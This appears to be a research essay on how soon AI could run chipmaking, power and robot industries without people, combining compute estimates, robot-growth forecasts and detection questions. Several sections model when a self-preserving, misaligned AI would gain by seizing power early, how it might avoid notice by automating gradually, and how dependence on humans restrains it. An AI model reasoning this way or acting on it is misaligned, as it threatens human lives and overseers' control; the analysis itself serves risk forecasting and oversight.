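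Another critic suspected that each generation of homemade robots would be less reliable and precise than the last. Suppose each original robot can build two others before it wears out, and each new generation builds 10% fewer per robot than the one before. Two robots would grow to 28 after seven generations and a thousand would grow to 14,000, after which the numbers would fall. The 10% is invented, and a good engineer might instead improve the design with practice. Still, the starting number matters, because a single bad fall could end a project with only two robots. People who find the salvage argument convincing accept that one robot alone wouldn't get far.

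### How many chips a mind needs

The salvage argument depends most on how much computing power a human-level mind needs. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate assumes that people or AIs have spent about three years making the software more efficient.

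Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain, whose roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, carry between 10 trillion and 100 trillion signals a second. If a computer needs one arithmetic operation per signal, 100 trillion operations a second would be enough, and the PC's graphics card does about 83 trillion. He considers 100 trillion a generous upper limit, because software that performed the brain's calculations without simulating its neurons might need only a hundredth as many operations.

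Commenters on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* estimated that much more hardware would be needed. One pointed out that the card can fetch only about a trillion bytes a second from its memory, so a brain-sized network would need 100 cards to keep up. A computer engineer who works on AI chips assumed that the machine must store a number for every connection and estimated that it would need about 960 data-center chips, costing $24 million.

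Byrnes doubts that every synapse holds separate information. He first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of a man who had memorized thousands of books. The new limit is about four times what the card can hold, but he did not change his odds. His biggest source of doubt is the possibility that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more hardware.

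He also concedes that if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it, the salvage story "basically falls apart". The table shows why, assuming that an AI inherits 20 million chips, loses 10% of them a year and can't make more. Each chip draws half a kilowatt, which about five ordinary rooftop panels in a sunny place could supply, with batteries. The 3,600 figure is a 2023 median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, converted into gaming cards. For simplicity, the table treats gaming cards and data-center chips as equivalent.

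| Chips per human-level mind | Basis | Minds at the start | Panels to run the first mind | Years until fewer than 1,000 minds remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Byrnes's estimate | 20 million | 5 | 94 |
| 100 | Speed of the card's memory | 200,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 960 | One stored number per connection | 21,000 | 4,800 | 29 |
| 3,600 | Metaculus median | 5,600 | 18,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | Byrnes's example of failure | 2,000 | 50,000 | 7 |

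Two robots could collect five panels in a day, but not 50,000. An AI that needed 10,000 chips per mind would have to take over a data center and its power supply intact. Even then it would start with only 2,000 minds, fewer than the 3,500 people Samsung expects to employ at its new site in Texas. Each mind might run several robots if simpler software handled routine movements, but the workforce would still be small.

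If chips wear out at a certain age, the AI would have much less time than the last column shows, although it could keep some chips switched off as spares. If rebuilding takes 300 years, as the critic guessed, the AI runs out of chips even on Byrnes's estimate.

Nobody can yet check which row is right, because nobody has built the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind. He expects it to work very differently from today's language models, which he thinks will never reach human level. If language models do reach it, the first human-level systems will probably need many chips, since the leading models already run on servers with several chips each.

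### General skill and specialist industry

Byrnes's argument also depends on general skill taking the place of specialist industry. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the world's eight billion people share essentially one brain design and have learned every trade without anyone redesigning the brain for each one. People also get much better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within a few hours. Byrnes expects human-level AI to learn in the same way, so nobody would have to develop separate software for plumbing, welding or industrial design.

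That seems right for steering a robot, where feedback is immediate and a mistake might mean a dropped cup. It is less convincing for chipmaking, where trial and error is slow and breaks machines. People also learn trades from other people. But an AI with thousands of copies could share whatever each copy learned, and it could study the abandoned plants, which people starting from textbooks alone could not do.

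If one chip can run a mind that learns like a good engineer, an AI could go a long time without reaching most of the industrial milestones, though it would eventually have to. If running such a mind takes thousands of chips, or if chipmaking can only be learned from people who already know how, the AI would have to reach several of those milestones before it could safely lose its human workforce.

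### Betting on industry that doesn't exist yet

An AI could act before it had a chip industry, but it would need confidence that it could build one before its existing chips ran out. It could also put off refueling power stations for a while, because most demand for electricity would disappear along with the people who used it. The AI would have to weigh the risk of failing to rebuild against the risk that people would shut it down or launch a rival while it waited.

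*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that wants to survive and expects its makers to delete it would sensibly prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model expecting replacement within months might have to go rogue as soon as it had any chance of winning.

Suppose an AI values running its own industry indefinitely at 100 and its own destruction at 0. It thinks that if it acts now, it has a 50% chance of overcoming human resistance and then a 20% chance of rebuilding industry in time, so acting now is worth 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10. If it waits ten years, until robots can run the industry, both chances rise to 90% and acting is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81, provided the AI is still running and unaltered by then. If its chance of lasting that long is *s*, waiting is worth 81*s*, so the AI does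 better by acting now only if *s* is below about 12%.

| Chance of rebuilding if it acts now | Value of acting now | Acting now is better if the chance of lasting ten years is below | Equivalent yearly risk of being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 3% | 29% |
| 20% | 10 | 12% | 19% |
| 70% | 35 | 43% | 8% |

An AI that considers itself fairly secure should wait in all three cases, while one that expects its makers to replace it next year should act in all three, even with a 5% chance of rebuilding. Byrnes's premises matter most for the AIs in between. If he is right and the chance of rebuilding is high, a yearly risk of 8% is enough to make early action attractive. A shorter wait favors waiting. Cotra considers self-sufficient AI plausible within five to ten years, and over five years the yearly risk in the middle row would have to exceed 34% to make early action attractive.

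An AI that waits could face more than the two outcomes in the example. One forum commenter suggested that an AI might accept changes to its goals, or even make them itself, if that preserved part of what it wanted. Suppose retraining would leave a version that achieved a fifth of the original's aims, worth 20. In the middle row, an AI that was certain it would be retrained would wait, since 20 is more than the 10 it could expect from acting. It would act only if its chance of rebuilding were above 40%. This is a reason to offer a misaligned AI something better than deletion, provided it believes the offer.

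Heninger objects that an AI that has never run an economy would be risking everything it values on an untested ability. Its 20% estimate would be a guess, and nobody could help if the guess were wrong. This is a strong reason for a secure AI to wait, but a weak one for an AI that expects deletion and sees no value in the system that will replace it. An AI that cared more about avoiding total loss than about winning a great deal would also need better odds than the table gives.

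Rivalry could also push an AI to act early. Another participant in these discussions proposed that a self-interested AI would earn money, rent its own servers and live quietly among people, spread across enough machines that nobody could shut it down. Someone replied that a rival misaligned AI might seize every computer and switch the first one off. An AI that took this threat seriously would want to move first, and if several AIs reasoned the same way, each would have reason to expect the others to hurry. But the rival would face the same shortage of robots and chip plants, which should make all of them slower to start.

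Neither threat gives an AI much reason to kill people. An AI that fears shutdown needs to control whoever could shut it down, and one that fears a rival needs to control the computers. Either AI could keep human workers for a few decades while they built more chips and robots, as Byrnes also describes. Killing everyone early makes sense only if the AI thinks it can't control people securely but can still rebuild alone. So an AI that acts early is more likely to seize power than to kill everyone, although a failed seizure could still kill a great many people.

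### Machines that grow

Small machines that reproduce themselves, whether biological or mechanical, might let an AI skip both robots and chip plants. Living cells show that self-reproduction at this scale is possible. A cell makes nearly all its own parts from simple chemicals and energy, so it comes close to the full closure that NASA's lunar factory lacked. But an AI would also need machines that do jobs such as repairing transformers and running software, which self-reproducing organisms like algae don't do.

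Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could develop small, partly biological machines that reproduce. Cotra imagines AI systems far smarter than people directing human and robot laboratory workers to develop them. She thinks this could happen before robots can run industry, and that a very low probability is hard to justify. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. People build airplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The research group Forethought puts small reproducing machines in the last of its three stages of industrial growth.

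Much of the disagreement is about experiments. One critic of Byrnes argued that game-playing AIs improved so fast because they could play unlimited games for free and always knew who had won. Laboratory work is slow, failures waste money and materials, and results are often ambiguous. The critic therefore expected even a brilliant AI to need at least a year of real-world experiments. During that time it would still need laboratories, supplies and probably people.

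After that, growth could be very fast. One gram of material that doubled every week would exceed 1,000 tons after 30 weeks if it had enough energy and raw materials. The date of this milestone therefore depends mainly on when the research succeeds, and counting factories or robots would not help predict it.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on this route, but he offers a version of it as a fallback. Since brains exist, he argues, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers from common materials such as plants and oxygen. Robots could tend them in vats if making chips proved too hard. He accepts that such devices might take ten years to train, which would make them irrelevant to a fast-moving crisis. But an AI with a large stock of salvaged chips and nobody left to oppose it might be able to wait that long.

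### How much protection dependence gives

Dependence on people holds back an AI only if the AI knows about it and has something to lose. The salvage scenario is beyond today's systems, but an AI could wrongly believe it was capable of it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists mistakes and overconfidence among the reasons an AI might try to take over too early. Such an AI could kill its maintainers and then fail to replace them, so people could die even if the sceptics are right about the engineering.

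Dependence on humans also restrains an AI less if it expects to be deleted next month than if it expects to be running in ten years. Companies replace their models often, so many AIs that care about their own survival could expect to be deleted soon.

The protection could also weaken before any chip plant runs without people. If someone showed that a human-level mind could run on a single gaming PC, and a few thousand sturdy robots were in use, an AI's estimate of its chance of rebuilding could rise sharply within months, even if chip plants and power stations still employed as many people as before.

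## The likely order of the milestones and the time between them

Most forecasters who have set out an order expect AI to take over research and other mental work first, then direct people through physical jobs, and later run mines and factories with robots. The gaps between these stages determine how long an AI that can outthink people would still need their labor. If AI could do its own research by 2030 and run the AI production stack by 2032, people's labor would give them bargaining power for two more years. If robots could not run the stack until 2060, they would keep that power for thirty years.

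### Why mental work comes first

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast robots could build more robots, gives several reasons to expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. Documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings already show how people do mental tasks, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Mental work such as AI research is also less varied than physical work. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as they have trained it, but would need years to make millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

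Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI companies plan to automate AI research first because that would speed up everything else they do.

AI-directed human labor can come next because it needs little more than phones with cameras and microphones. An AI could advise each worker in real time, improve whole production lines and coordinate many people on complicated projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. To get this figure, Forethought multiplies a factor of two from bringing average workers closer to the best, three from running average firms as well as top ones, and two from office workers taking up manual jobs once AI does their old ones.

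The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Top firms tend to employ the best workers, so the first two factors partly count the same advantage twice. Top firms may also own better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. The office workers would also need tools and materials, and better management alone can't make mines and power stations deliver ten times as much.

Still, even a much smaller gain would make manual labor more valuable before robots made it less so. Binder also expects that a rush to build robots could temporarily draw more people into factories. During those years, a misaligned AI might have a stronger reason than it does today to keep manual workers healthy and paid, although it would no longer need their knowledge.

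### Where the order is disputed

Robots might come before the best AI researchers. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* imagines an AI that codes better than any person but is still about 18 months from superintelligence, because the newest learning methods need a lot of data. China edges ahead by using AI more widely and making more computing hardware, largely thanks to its robots. The United States and China sabotage each other, and the conflict escalates into a war fought mainly with drones and robots, which China wins because its industry expands faster. One imagined future can't show that this order is likely, but if AIs have to learn from experience on the job, a country with more robots and more users will collect that experience faster.

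Accounts also differ on when military handover happens. Cotra describes fully automated armies only at the end of her sequence, when AI production has reached supremacy, while in the 2032 story, robots fight a war before superintelligence exists. Flying weapons could easily come early, because factories already make them in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times its output of humanoids. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones started in workshops rather than ordinary factories and raised their output to more than 2 million a year. An AI could therefore have plenty of drones that can destroy substations long before it has enough robots to repair them.

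Forecasters also disagree about which industrial job will need people longest. Lee's examples of mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces suggest scattered maintenance, while his argument about unwritten skill suggests work at chip plants and the firms that make their equipment. Companies probably have a stronger financial reason to automate the chip work sooner, because a chip plant that opens a year late loses billions of dollars, whereas a robot that replaces a cable in a crawl space saves a few hours' pay. If companies automate whatever pays best, scattered maintenance is likely to come last. It would also come last for an AI that could learn any trade but lacked robots. An AI with plenty of robots but little know-how would automate the making of chip equipment last.

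The sequence could also stall if companies keep pairing specialized machines with people, which Lee expects them to do. He would see rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people still had an essential role.

### How soon robots could double their own number

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimated how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies and physical technology were otherwise the same as today. Its two methods each gave about a year.

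One way to estimate how quickly automated factories could double is to divide the value of manufacturing capital by the value manufacturers add each year. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought writes billions, evidently by mistake). If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing could reproduce its capital in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. Forethought adjusts this time upward because complex factories take time to build and wages make up roughly half the cost of producing capital. It adjusts the time downward because automated factories could run day and night, and very capable AI managers might make them two to four times as productive. On balance, Forethought estimates a year or less.

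The other method estimates how soon a humanoid would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace would do the work of six such people, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. This estimate is too low because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, but if the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to recover it in one. The factory's share of each robot's cost would then rise tenfold, which pushes the estimate up to one or two years. Counting the saved wages of engineers and managers brings it back to about a year. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

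Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but the appendix concludes that it would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades." The factory method leaves out most of the industry that factories rely on, such as mines and power stations, which would have to double too. Much of what factories make is food, medicine and fuel, and a dairy can't switch to making gearboxes. The payback method uses today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. These problems make "a few years" the safer estimate.

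Forethought expects growth to speed up later, because factories usually get cheaper to run and equip as they make more. In the industries it looked at, production typically had to double between one and ten times for the cost to halve. It therefore guesses that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. In the long run, it thinks robots might double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are little evidence of when machines could reach them.

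### Counting what every industry needs from the others

Binder's estimate from August 2026 includes the mines and power stations. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one owns. Binder combines them with John von Neumann's result for the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it turns its output back into more capacity.

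Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an economy has one industry that makes machines and another that makes materials. Making one new machine a year takes one existing machine and one ton of materials, and producing a ton of materials a year takes half a machine. Each new machine per year therefore requires 1.5 existing ones, so the stock can grow by 1 / 1.5, or 67%, a year. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 57% and doubles in about 18 months. If a ton of materials took a whole machine, growth after wear would drop to 40% and doubling would take about two years. Von Neumann's method does the same calculation for hundreds of industries at once and finds the mix that lets them all grow together as fast as possible.

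Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. This is mainly because it could reinvest more of its output than people do today. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no workers for extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double its output every 20 months.

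That growth rate applies once the robots and factories exist, so Binder also modeled the transition from today's economy, using a simpler version of the model with 71 sectors. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants are expensive and the sector is already large. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units a year on a similar schedule. The gap between the milestones therefore depends more on the transition than on the yearly doubling.

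The model starts with AI that can do any remote job as well as a person. Binder writes that today's systems are not close to this and nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The estimate therefore gives a duration but no start date. It also can't show whether robots will follow AI researchers by one year or ten while neither kind of AI exists.

The tables also leave out unwritten know-how. They record a chip engineer's skill only as a wage, which the model replaces with the cost of a robot and some computing. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, but that doesn't address the possibility that AI workers won't know how to do the job. Even with 402 industries, the tables are too coarse to show that a single essential product, such as the mirrors in a lithography machine, is missing if the rest of its industry keeps running.

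Binder's estimate is cautious in assuming no new technology and no redesign of factories around robots, either of which would speed up growth. But replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth, making the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Binder expects that if machines couldn't do some tasks at first, AI would probably learn them before those tasks limited growth. If people still did one task in 20, those tasks would limit growth once the economy had grown twentyfold, which takes 4.3 doublings. People would therefore stay essential for more than four years if the economy doubled every year, or nearly nine if it doubled every two years.

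Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its factory method, so their agreement on yearly doubling is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

### Forecasts with dates

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, then parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. At parity, companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The AIs they produced would need far less data to learn skills such as mining or operating a robot, so automating AI production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

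Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. By her reasoning, research supremacy would come around the start of 2031, production adequacy between then and mid-2032, and production supremacy after that. The Redwood post's own medians are later: early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for a milestone that combines AI production with winning wars. These dates account for ordinary regulation but mostly not for a determined government effort to slow AI down.

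The time between two median dates tends to exceed the wait a forecaster expects. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 12, and the next milestone then has the same odds. The median for each wait is 2 years. But there is only a 36% chance that both are quick, so the median date for the second milestone is 14 years away, 12 years after the median for the first. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work are about 3.5 years apart, but it expects a wait of only about 1.75 years. The typical gap between Cotra's research and production milestones may likewise be shorter than the roughly two years her dates suggest.

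Cotra's forecast for full self-sufficiency fits these dates. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might arrive within five years and would more likely than not arrive within ten, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work in parallel, while Lee expects manufacturers to need 10 to 20 years to make enough robots after one with human abilities exists.

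*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors, is the best-known scenario with dates, and it is much faster than either. It describes superintelligence arriving in December 2027 and, in one of its two endings, an AI takeover by 2030. The misaligned AI gets people to help build the industry it will need to survive without them. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the scenario shows roughly the course they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later, and they call much of it guesswork.

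The speed of AI 2027's takeoff depends on AI making AI research many times faster. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that people without AI would need about 95 years to get from an AI far better than the best human researcher to superintelligence. It then assumes that such an AI works 250 times as fast, which cuts the time to under five months. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes this step. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI couldn't speed up 5% of the research, perhaps because experiments take time, the total speedup could never exceed 20 times, and the 95 years would become almost five. The forecast's range for superintelligence, from June 2027 to after 2100, includes that possibility.

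The forecast dates have since moved both later and earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the median date for an AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is still more than a year after March 2027, when the scenario had placed a similar milestone.

| Forecast | Date or speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence | December 2027 (median April 2028) | AI speeds up AI research hundreds of times |
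| Kokotajlo, automated coding | Mid-2028 | Covers software only |
| Cotra, research parity | Early 2030 | AI agents keep improving at research |
| Cotra, production parity | Mid-2032 | AI learns physical trades quickly; enough robots |
| Redwood Research, parity in production and war | Late 2034 | No determined government slowdown |
| Cotra, self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 | Industry adopts new abilities within about two years |
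| Lee, self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046, median about 2076 | A human-level robot first, then 10 to 20 years of manufacturing |
| Forethought, first doubling of robots | About one to a few years | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies |
| Binder, doubling of output | One to two years | Every task automated; no new technology |

### How much the doubling time matters

Denain and Rivière suppose that factories will make about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 10 million a year would take a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. The table shows how long this would take at different growth rates.

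| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Years to reach 10 million a year | Date reached, starting at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | IDC's count for the year to mid-2026 | 2.4 | Spring 2030 |
| 9 months | Denain and Rivière's assumption for late 2027 | 4.2 | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | Forethought and Binder, after full automation | 5.6 | Mid-2033 |
| 2 years | Binder's economy without fossil fuels | 11.3 | Spring 2039 |
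| 6 years | Most recent doubling of all the world's robots | 34 | Late 2061 |

Cotra's date for production parity fits the nine-month row if we assume that the AI production stack needs roughly 10 million robots a year. It might need far fewer.

If growth speeds up as Forethought expects, the times in the slower rows are too long. For example, if the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the remaining 2.6 doublings take 1.3 years, for a total of 4.3 years.

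The number of robots in use matters more than yearly output. If output doubled every two years, factories would have made 10 million robots in total after 8.4 years, three years before they reached 10 million a year. If output doubled every nine months, the difference would be only a few weeks. Both estimates ignore breakdowns, which would matter more in the slow case because the earliest robots would have had longer to wear out.

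Recent shipment counts support the table's faster rows. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The increase from the first half of the year to the third quarter implies a doubling about every eight months. Forecasters have also raised their figures. Morgan Stanley increased its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026). IDC raised its worldwide forecast for 2030 by half, to 750,000, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026).

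In long-range commercial forecasts, growth nevertheless slows. If humanoid shipments reach 50,000 in 2026, IDC's forecast implies that they will double about once a year until 2030. According to Laurente-Ticong's *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*, JPMorgan expects US factories to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, which is one doubling every two to two and a half years between 2030 and 2035. Denain and Rivière calculate that if the growth of 2022 to 2025 continued, it would give about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031. They consider this figure very speculative, partly because few buyers yet want humanoids for useful work.

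Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for manufacturing is less pessimistic than it sounds, because he has in mind 100 million to a billion robots. Starting from 200,000 a year, factories would make 100 million in that time if output doubled roughly every 15 months to three years. The dispute is mostly about what has to happen before large-scale manufacturing begins. Manufacturing takes up only 10 to 20 of the 50 years in Lee's median forecast, and most of the forecast is time for robots to become capable enough and AIs to learn enough.

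### Self-driving cars and wartime factories

Lee relies heavily on the history of self-driving cars to estimate that wait. Google started its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Lee recalls that about ten years ago the software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard. An error rate has to halve 6.6 times to fall from 1% to 0.01%, which takes 3.3 years if it halves every six months and 13 years if it halves every two years.

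In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra restates his argument for why such progress can't always be hurried. A self-driving car has to meet rare failures on real roads to learn from them. Its makers must wait for those failures to happen, and the public may not want to be exposed to them.

The comparison with self-driving cars is strong for jobs such as repairing power lines, where faults are rare and varied and mistakes are dangerous. It is weaker for a robot that sorts parts in a fenced factory, because the robot can drop a part and try again, while a car can't undo a collision. Companies can also run thousands of robots on the same task and share what each one learns. Cotra adds that the AI industry is less regulated than consumer transport and more eager to adopt new technology, so she expects shorter delays in that industry.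 Waymo did eventually succeed, so its history is better evidence of a delay than of a permanent barrier.

Starship's delivery robots have spread slowly even though Lee thought their hardware needed no big breakthrough, which is evidence that thin profits can also hold robots back. An AI that wanted independence would not care about thin profits, but until it controlled factories it would get only the robots that companies chose to build.

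Wartime production is the best evidence that manufacturers can move fast once a product works. According to figures compiled by Denain and Rivière, American tank output grew 2.6-fold a year before wartime demand surged and 4.5-fold a year afterward. American synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to 4.7-fold a year, though building the industry from near zero still took four years, even with government money and great urgency. Output of artillery shells in the United States and Europe was flat before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and then grew 1.7-fold a year. In peacetime, Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after groundbreaking.

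These cases provide little evidence about how long it takes to make a new machine dependable, since engineers already knew how to build a tank or a shell. Governments could also move workers and factories from one industry to another, and output fell sharply when the demand ended. A sudden demand for robots might be larger than the demand in any of these cases, because the market for physical labor is so large, but it would start without a large workforce trained to repair them.

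One history measures how long a machine takes to become dependable and the other how long it takes to become plentiful, so adding the two gives a rough date for plentiful, dependable robots. Suppose dependable robots are ten years away, roughly as far off as 99.99% turned out to be for Waymo's software, and output then takes 4.2 years to grow from 200,000 to 10 million a year. Robots would be plentiful around 2041. If they became dependable in two years instead, they would be plentiful around the end of 2032, close to Cotra's forecast for production parity. Both estimates assume that factories expand only once robots are dependable. The two periods could overlap if investors paid for expansion earlier.

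### What would lengthen or shorten the gaps

The time between AI automating research and AI automating production depends partly on when research is automated. If that happened in 2028, there would be few robots, little spare capacity to make gearboxes and almost no experience of running chip plants without staff. If it happened in 2040, all of these might have been growing for more than a decade, and the remaining steps could be quick. Automating research earlier would therefore bring the industrial milestones forward but could lengthen the wait between automated research and automated production. Better AI engineers would shorten that wait by improving designs, but concrete would still take almost as long to set, and power plants would still take time to build.

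Companies could shorten the gap in advance. A chip plant that records how its technicians work, or a mine that switches to driverless trucks, leaves less for a later AI to do. Cotra's forecast relies on this, because she expects companies to have automated much of the AI production stack for ordinary business reasons before AI reaches its full abilities. Factories can also convert quickly. Ford turned a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and a car plant already has much of what a robot maker needs. Robots that helped to build factories and components would shorten the gap further, mainly after the first few million were at work.

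Public resistance would lengthen the time between milestones. Laurente-Ticong cites a 2026 survey by the Capgemini Research Institute in which 61% of US executives expected a lack of social acceptance to be a critical obstacle to humanoids. In the same survey, 3% of organizations were expanding their use of humanoids across several sites. People may also refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece, which would slow the stage in which AI directs human workers, a stage that is supposed to come before robot factories.

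Governments could slow the build-out too, but Binder doubts that they could stop it, because a state that banned the robots would see its neighbors get richer and a country that held back would fall behind one that didn't. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, which could let a country lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to build with it. If they do, the gap between milestones might be shortest in a country that was not the first to automate research, and a slow build-out in the leading country would not guarantee a slow one elsewhere.

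## Would people notice the milestones being passed?

People might not be able to tell when AI had become self-sufficient, even though forecasts give a date for it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects an "ambiguous period" in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common and people still do scattered tasks throughout the AI production stack. Nobody would be sure how replaceable those people were.

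### Why a crossing could go unseen

The most direct test would be to send all the human workers home and see what stopped, but no company would pay for that. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that people will have trouble telling when AIs first reach adequacy at research, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

The delay between adequacy and the switch to machines alone could be long. Suppose machines alone can at first produce 1% of what a staffed plant produces, and that this share doubles every year. They would match the staffed plant after 6.6 years. If the owner waited until then to switch, outsiders would probably not learn that machines could run the plant alone until more than six years after adequacy.

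Software makes it harder to see when a milestone is passed. A better control program could reach a million robots in a week without immediately changing the number of robots, factories or employees.

No single organization sees the whole stack either. A chipmaker knows its own staffing and something about its suppliers, and a nuclear regulator knows who works in plant control rooms, but nobody has the job of putting these facts together. Testing each site separately could also give the wrong answer about the whole stack. Suppose each of 50 essential sites has a 95% chance of running for a year without its own staff, provided that its suppliers and the grid keep working. Every manager could accurately report that their site hardly needs people. Yet the chance that all 50 would last the year is 0.95^50, or about 8%, if the failures are independent.

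The opposite error is also possible. Each manager might report that their own site can't run without people, while an AI with access to all 50 sites could move robots and spare parts between them.

Each step would be ordinary automation and would look like it. Samsung has business reasons to put repair robots in its fabs, and mines have business reasons to buy driverless trucks. Job statistics might not reveal the change either, because employment can grow while the labor needed per unit of output falls. Suppose the stack's output grows by 50% a year while the human labor needed per unit falls by 30% a year. Employment then grows by 5% a year, since 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. After ten years the stack would employ 63% more people than at the start, but an AI content with the original output would need less than 3% of the original workforce.

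### What would be hard to hide

Heavy industry is hard to hide. Chip plants, power stations and mines show up in satellite pictures, and market researchers count humanoid robots every quarter.

These counts are rough, but they are accurate enough to detect any large increase. Estimates of humanoid robot output in 2025 differ by more than 10,000, so an extra thousand robots could go unnoticed. An extra ten million would be noticed, because their joints would use 20 years of the world's current production of planetary reducers.

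This is why Heninger, in the AI Impacts post, expects an AI's practice runs to be easier to spot than its motives. He also warns that people might make "an obviously dangerous request" by asking an AI to test whether it could recreate itself, for example by designing spacecraft that build copies of themselves.

The argument is convincing if an AI has to practice in secret, but it may not have to. An AI that controlled the repair robots Samsung plans for its fabs would get its practice openly, with the company paying for it. In the discussion of *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that the difficulty of repairing hardware counts against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". A commenter on the same post added that an AI could subtly encourage people to do more robotics research.

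People would probably see companies automating work but learn little from it, since they already know this is happening. They would need to find out whether one AI, or several cooperating AIs, could combine skills that different firms had paid for separately.

### How visible each milestone would be

As long as there are too few general physical robots to replace the stack's workers, this milestone is easy to see coming, because building millions more would take years. That warning gets weaker as the fleet grows. Once ten million robots are stacking shelves and loading machines, a software update could make them capable of general repair work without any new factories for outsiders to notice.

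Chipmaking happens at relatively few sites, and their owners record everyone who enters. It is much harder to see whether an AI has the engineers' know-how, because that knowledge would build up in company files and trained models. A handful of equipment makers could give a government a good indication of this, if they were willing to share how often they still send engineers to fabs.

The point at which power, data centers and repairs no longer need human workers would be the easiest milestone to track if operators opened their maintenance logs to outsiders. But a utility has an incentive to exaggerate its need for crews when it wants permission to raise prices, and to play it down when it wants to impress investors.

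Governments routinely hide what their weapons can do, though rivals spend heavily on finding out and wars reveal a good deal. A handover of military command to AI would be harder to detect than a robot army, because officers could keep signing orders long after they had stopped judging whether the orders were sound. If officers rejected fewer of the AI's recommendations, the AI might have improved or the officers might have stopped checking. An army could find out which by planting bad recommendations in exercises and counting how many the officers caught.

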